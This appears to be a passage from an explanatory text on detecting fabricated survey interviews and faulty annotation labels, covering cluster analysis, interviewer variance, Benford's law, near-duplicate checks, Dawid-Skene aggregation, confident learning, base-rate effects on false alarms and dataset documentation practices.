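If a dataset links each record to its gatherer, even by a code number, an investigator can look for people whose records are unlike everyone else's. Winker and colleagues tried this on the real and invented interviews from the Giessen experiment. They expected fakers to avoid extreme answers, for example, and to choose fictitious titles from a list of magazines. A program scored each set of interviews on many such habits, with no information about which sets were fake. It then sorted the sets into two groups, moving one at a time until the members of each group were as alike as it could make them.

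Each of the 78 students produced one real set and one invented set. The program put 70 sets in one group, and 61 of these were invented. It therefore caught 78 per cent of the invented sets and wrongly flagged nine of the real ones, or 12 per cent. The students had a reason to fake well, because those whose invented sets escaped detection could win a prize.

Half the data in this experiment was invented, and few surveys contain that much. With the same error rates, among 100 interviewers, five of them fakers, the method would flag about 15 people, of whom only four would be fakers. It might do worse, because the program always makes two groups and could separate honest interviewers by region instead.

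Olbrich reports that in SHARE, a European survey of older people, a cluster analysis sorted real from fake interviews with 94.3 per cent accuracy in one round. But when researchers used it to search the next round, only 52 of the 1,226 interviews they flagged were fake. Fakers can also improve. In an experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues (2013), which Olbrich also cites, students learned after each round how convincing their fakes had been, and a detection program's accuracy fell from 96 to 86 per cent.

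People who invent answers seem to draw on their own lives. Landrock calculated how much of the variation in the Giessen answers came from differences between interviewers:

ICC = variance between interviewers / total variance

For four answers, including income and healthy eating, this share was between 2 and 7 per cent in the real interviews and between 17 and 21 per cent in the invented ones. The interviewers had also filled in the questionnaire themselves, and for every extra €100 in a faker's own monthly income, the incomes they invented were about €11 higher. Invented incomes also varied too little, with a standard deviation of roughly €200, compared with €380 in the real interviews. Landrock recommends that survey organisers ask interviewers to complete the questionnaire too, so that organisers can detect links between interviewers' own answers and the ones they submit.

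Interviewers can account for a large share of the variation in answers without having fabricated any. Olbrich cites a German survey in which they accounted for up to 38 per cent of the variation in answers to financial knowledge questions, possibly because some of them helped respondents. The Giessen students all worked on one campus, but gatherers who work in different towns will also record real differences between those towns.

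Another check is to ask about something that should not change. Adults' height hardly varies from year to year, so Olbrich looked for interviewers whose respondents often reported a height that differed from the previous year's figure or from a measurement. All four surveys in the study had such interviewers. An annotation company could run a similar check by giving an annotator the same image twice, several weeks apart.

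### Fakers who change their methods

The average of a person's records can hide a change over time. For this reason, Olbrich modelled how interviewers' records developed from their first interview to their last. The measure, D, was how much the answers varied within blocks of questions that used the same scale. Someone who ticks "4" all the way down the page produces a low D. For the t-th interview by a given interviewer, the model is

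D = (β₀ + u) + (β₁ + v) log t + e

β₀ and β₁ describe interviewers in general. For each interviewer, u is the departure from the usual starting level, v is the departure from the usual trend, and e is the remaining variation from one interview to the next. The size of e can also differ between interviewers.

Olbrich tested the model on a survey of refugees in Germany in which one of the 98 interviewers had invented all 289 interviews they submitted, about 6 per cent of the total. This interviewer's average D was unremarkable, but their D varied far less between interviews than anyone else's. They had apparently found a convincing pattern and kept repeating it. The model also picked out two interviewers whose D fell sharply over time. The survey company confirmed that both had broken the rules, but couldn't establish which of their interviews were fake.

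The method needs many records per person, and Olbrich warns that trends are hard to detect with fewer than ten. It can't identify a single fake interview by someone who is otherwise honest. The choice of measure also matters. Olbrich repeated the analysis with the share of extreme answers and the share of rounded numbers, and neither exposed all three interviewers.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers in Chicago who had tampered with their pupils' tests by finding classes whose scores changed unexpectedly and whose answer sheets looked suspicious, for example because many pupils had the same run of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating also seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

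Jacob and Levitt then checked their predictions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes how the city retested more than 100 classrooms chosen with the help of their algorithm. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the algorithm had flagged for likely cheating. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept most of those gains. The retest served as a reference record, and the researchers couldn't adjust their method to fit it because they had made their predictions first.

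### Records without names or times

Sometimes an investigator has only the answers to check for signs of fabrication. In *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?*, Walzenbach (2021) studied 821 face-to-face interviews from a German survey about fair pay. Interviewers had admitted to inventing 44 of them after postcards, time stamps and phone calls raised suspicion. The fakers tended to avoid the ends of the scale. They chose the lowest answer 5 per cent of the time and the highest 8 per cent, compared with 14 and 20 per cent in genuine interviews. They also claimed that 27 per cent of respondents had never had a job, when the true figure was about 10 per cent. This answer let them skip 16 questions.

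Walzenbach built a statistical model from such signs and treated the most suspicious 5 per cent of interviews as fake. This caught 22 of the 44 fakes and wrongly flagged 20 of the 777 genuine interviews (2.6 per cent). The model would probably do worse on a new survey, since Walzenbach seems to have fitted and tested it on the same interviews.

The survey also included a question designed to catch faked interviews. Its organisers had told interviewers that Portugal had the highest income inequality in Europe, but that only experts knew this and most people would guess somewhere like Poland or Romania. None of the faked interviews gave Portugal as the answer, but few genuine respondents did either. Answering Portugal was therefore good evidence that an interview was genuine, while any other answer was only weak evidence that it was faked.

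A better-known test looks at digits. In many collections of numbers that range widely in size, the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who invent numbers may not know this, so their numbers may not follow the law. In Walzenbach's data, however, the genuine amounts didn't follow it either. About 32 per cent of them began with 2, against an expected 18 per cent, presumably because many German monthly incomes lie between €2,000 and €3,000. Among the fake amounts, 41 per cent began with 2. Walzenbach suggests comparing each interviewer's numbers with those of the whole sample instead, which again requires knowing which interviewer recorded each number.

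Copied records can show up as near-duplicates. Kuriakose and Robbins proposed in 2016 that two respondents who give the same answer to 85 per cent or more of the questions are probably not both genuine. Researchers at the Pew Research Center replied that honest people can match this closely, depending on the questions and the population. A simple calculation supports them. On 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions to which 90 per cent of people give the same answer, two strangers will agree on at least 17 about half the time. If each question instead has five equally popular answers, the chance is less than one in a billion.

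Near-duplicates are still worth following up. Olbrich examined ten years of a survey of ten countries in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe, and found that near-duplicates had badly affected one country's data for several years. Further checks traced them to the interviewers' supervisors, and the publisher removed the data. An investigator who compared only the interviewers might have blamed the wrong people.

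Detectors of model-written text also need only the record. Some are trained on examples of human and model writing, and others measure how predictable each word is to a language model. OpenAI said that its own detector, released in January 2023, caught 26 per cent of model-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. The company withdrew it that July. Newer detectors may do much better, but their accuracy depends on the length of the text, the model that wrote it and how much the worker edited it. A crowd worker's two-sentence answer contains little evidence for a detector to use.

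### Three labels for the same image

Collecting several labels for each item can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a widely used method that treats both the true answers and the annotators' error rates as unknown. It starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote. It then calculates how often each annotator departs from that guess, gives more weight to those who rarely do, and uses those weights to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

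The weights can overturn a majority. Say annotator A is right 95 per cent of the time, and B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time. A labels an image "pedestrian" and the other two label it "no pedestrian". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that there is a pedestrian are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 8.4

which is a probability of about 89 per cent.

The program can estimate these accuracies without knowing any true answers, because accurate annotators agree with other people more often. If mistakes are independent and equally common for both answers, two annotators with accuracies a and b agree on a share G of the items, where

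2G − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A agrees with B on 59 per cent of images, and with C on 59 per cent, while B and C agree on 52 per cent. The left-hand side is therefore 0.18 for each pair that includes A and 0.04 for B and C. This gives (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, so a is 0.95. (An accuracy of 0.05 would also fit, so the method has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.)

If B and C instead copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, they agree on every image, and the figure for that pair rises from 0.04 to 1. The same calculation now puts the accuracy of A, the only careful annotator, at 59 per cent and that of B and C at 100 per cent. If all three had copied from the chatbot, they would never have disagreed, and the calculation would have found no errors.

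With more annotators, an investigator might notice that two of them agree suspiciously often. The investigator would still need another check, such as images with known answers, to find out whether the two agree because they both have good judgement or because they both rely on the same bad source.

### A model as the second annotator

When each item has only one label, a model's prediction can serve as a second. *Confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, is based on this idea. The developer divides the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

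The program then sets a threshold for each category, which is the model's average confidence in that category for items with that label. If images labelled "pedestrian" average a 70 per cent probability of "pedestrian", the program flags any image labelled "no pedestrian" that scores 70 per cent or more for "pedestrian". It also counts these cases to estimate how often annotators mistake each category for another. Crowd workers who reviewed flagged labels in the ten test sets confirmed that about half were wrong.

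Separate thresholds help when annotators make one kind of mistake much more often than another. In the earlier example, where annotators missed 60 per cent of pedestrians however visible they were, the threshold for "pedestrian" would be about 40 per cent, low enough for the program to flag the missed ones.

Confident learning flags labels that disagree with a model's predictions. It works when similar items have different labels, but it can't find a mistake that annotators make every time. If annotators miss every half-hidden pedestrian and find all the others, the model will learn that a half-hidden person is not a pedestrian. Its predictions will match the wrong labels, and confident learning will flag nothing.

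### Five hundred fakes in ten thousand records

Even a good test produces many false alarms when fabrication is rare. If 500 of 10,000 records are fabricated, a test that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine records will flag 400 fabricated records and 475 genuine ones. Only 46 per cent of its flags will be correct.

A developer who deleted all 875 records would reduce the fabricated share from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, but would lose 475 genuine records. Those are unlikely to be a random selection, because tests for unusual answers and for speed remove genuine records from unusual people and the fastest experts. The deletions could therefore make coverage worse.

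Flags are more useful for deciding which records to check. Phoning the people named in all 875 flagged records would expose 400 fakes, while phoning those named in 875 records chosen at random would expose about 44. Winker and colleagues recommend their own method for this purpose.

Applying a second test to the flagged records can also narrow the list. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag 320 of the 400 fakes and about 24 of the 475 genuine records, so 93 per cent of the records still flagged will be fakes. If both tests react to short, hurried answers, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the second will improve accuracy much less.

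### What 14 per cent can mean

Labels alone can't always show how many of them are wrong. If π is the true share of positive cases and annotators flip a share r of labels at random, the share labelled positive is

r + π(1 − 2r)

Suppose 14 per cent of the labels are positive. The true rate may be 14 per cent with no errors, 10 per cent with 5 per cent of labels flipped (0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.14), or zero with 14 per cent of labels flipped. A larger dataset doesn't help tell these apart, because all three would produce the same 14 per cent.

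The difference matters to anyone who uses the positive cases. If none of the 10,000 labels is wrong, all 1,400 positives are real. If 5 per cent were flipped, 450 of the 1,400 are false, and 50 real positives are labelled negative. A developer who wants to correct for known error rates during training would need to know which case applies.

A second, independent label for each item would help distinguish error-free labels from labels with random errors. If there were no errors, the two labels would always match. If 5 per cent of the labels in each set were randomly flipped, they would differ on 9.5 per cent of items. But two annotators who made the same errors would also always match.

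A sample of reference records avoids this problem. If an expert with enough time re-reads 400 randomly chosen items, an error rate of 5 per cent should produce about 20 corrections, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a hundred million. The estimated error rate would still be accurate only to within about two percentage points.

### What published datasets leave out

Many of these checks depend on information that publishers often leave out. *Temporal Simultaneity* cites a review by Klie and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 papers introducing language datasets, which found that the papers routinely under-reported quality checks. Publishers often combine several annotators' answers into one label and release only that, which rules out the method of Dawid and Skene. Known fakes are also scarce, because survey organisations usually delete them. Olbrich notes that a survey that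 reports fabrication can look worse than one that mentions no checks, which gives organisations a reason not to report it.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for developers to answer when they release a dataset annotated by crowd workers. The questions cover the exact instructions, the choice of annotators, the platform and the pay. They also cover how the developers assessed quality, whether they analysed disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

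None of the questions covers whether annotators had an output target or a time limit for each item. The accompanying advice mentions time per item only as something to estimate carefully so that piece rates are fair. In an invented example of a completed form, the developers reject answers that arrive too quickly and assume that any remaining careless answers are randomly distributed. A quota could easily make that assumption false, for instance if hurried annotators made most of their mistakes on the hardest posts.

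Developers could make later checks much easier by publishing a code for each gatherer, a time stamp for each record, a list of skipped items and each day's target. Outside researchers could then compare records from before and after a target rose, as annotation companies already can. The time of every label in the Setswana dataset is already public. Díaz and colleagues warn that personal details can make annotators identifiable, so the codes should not match the workers' platform accounts.
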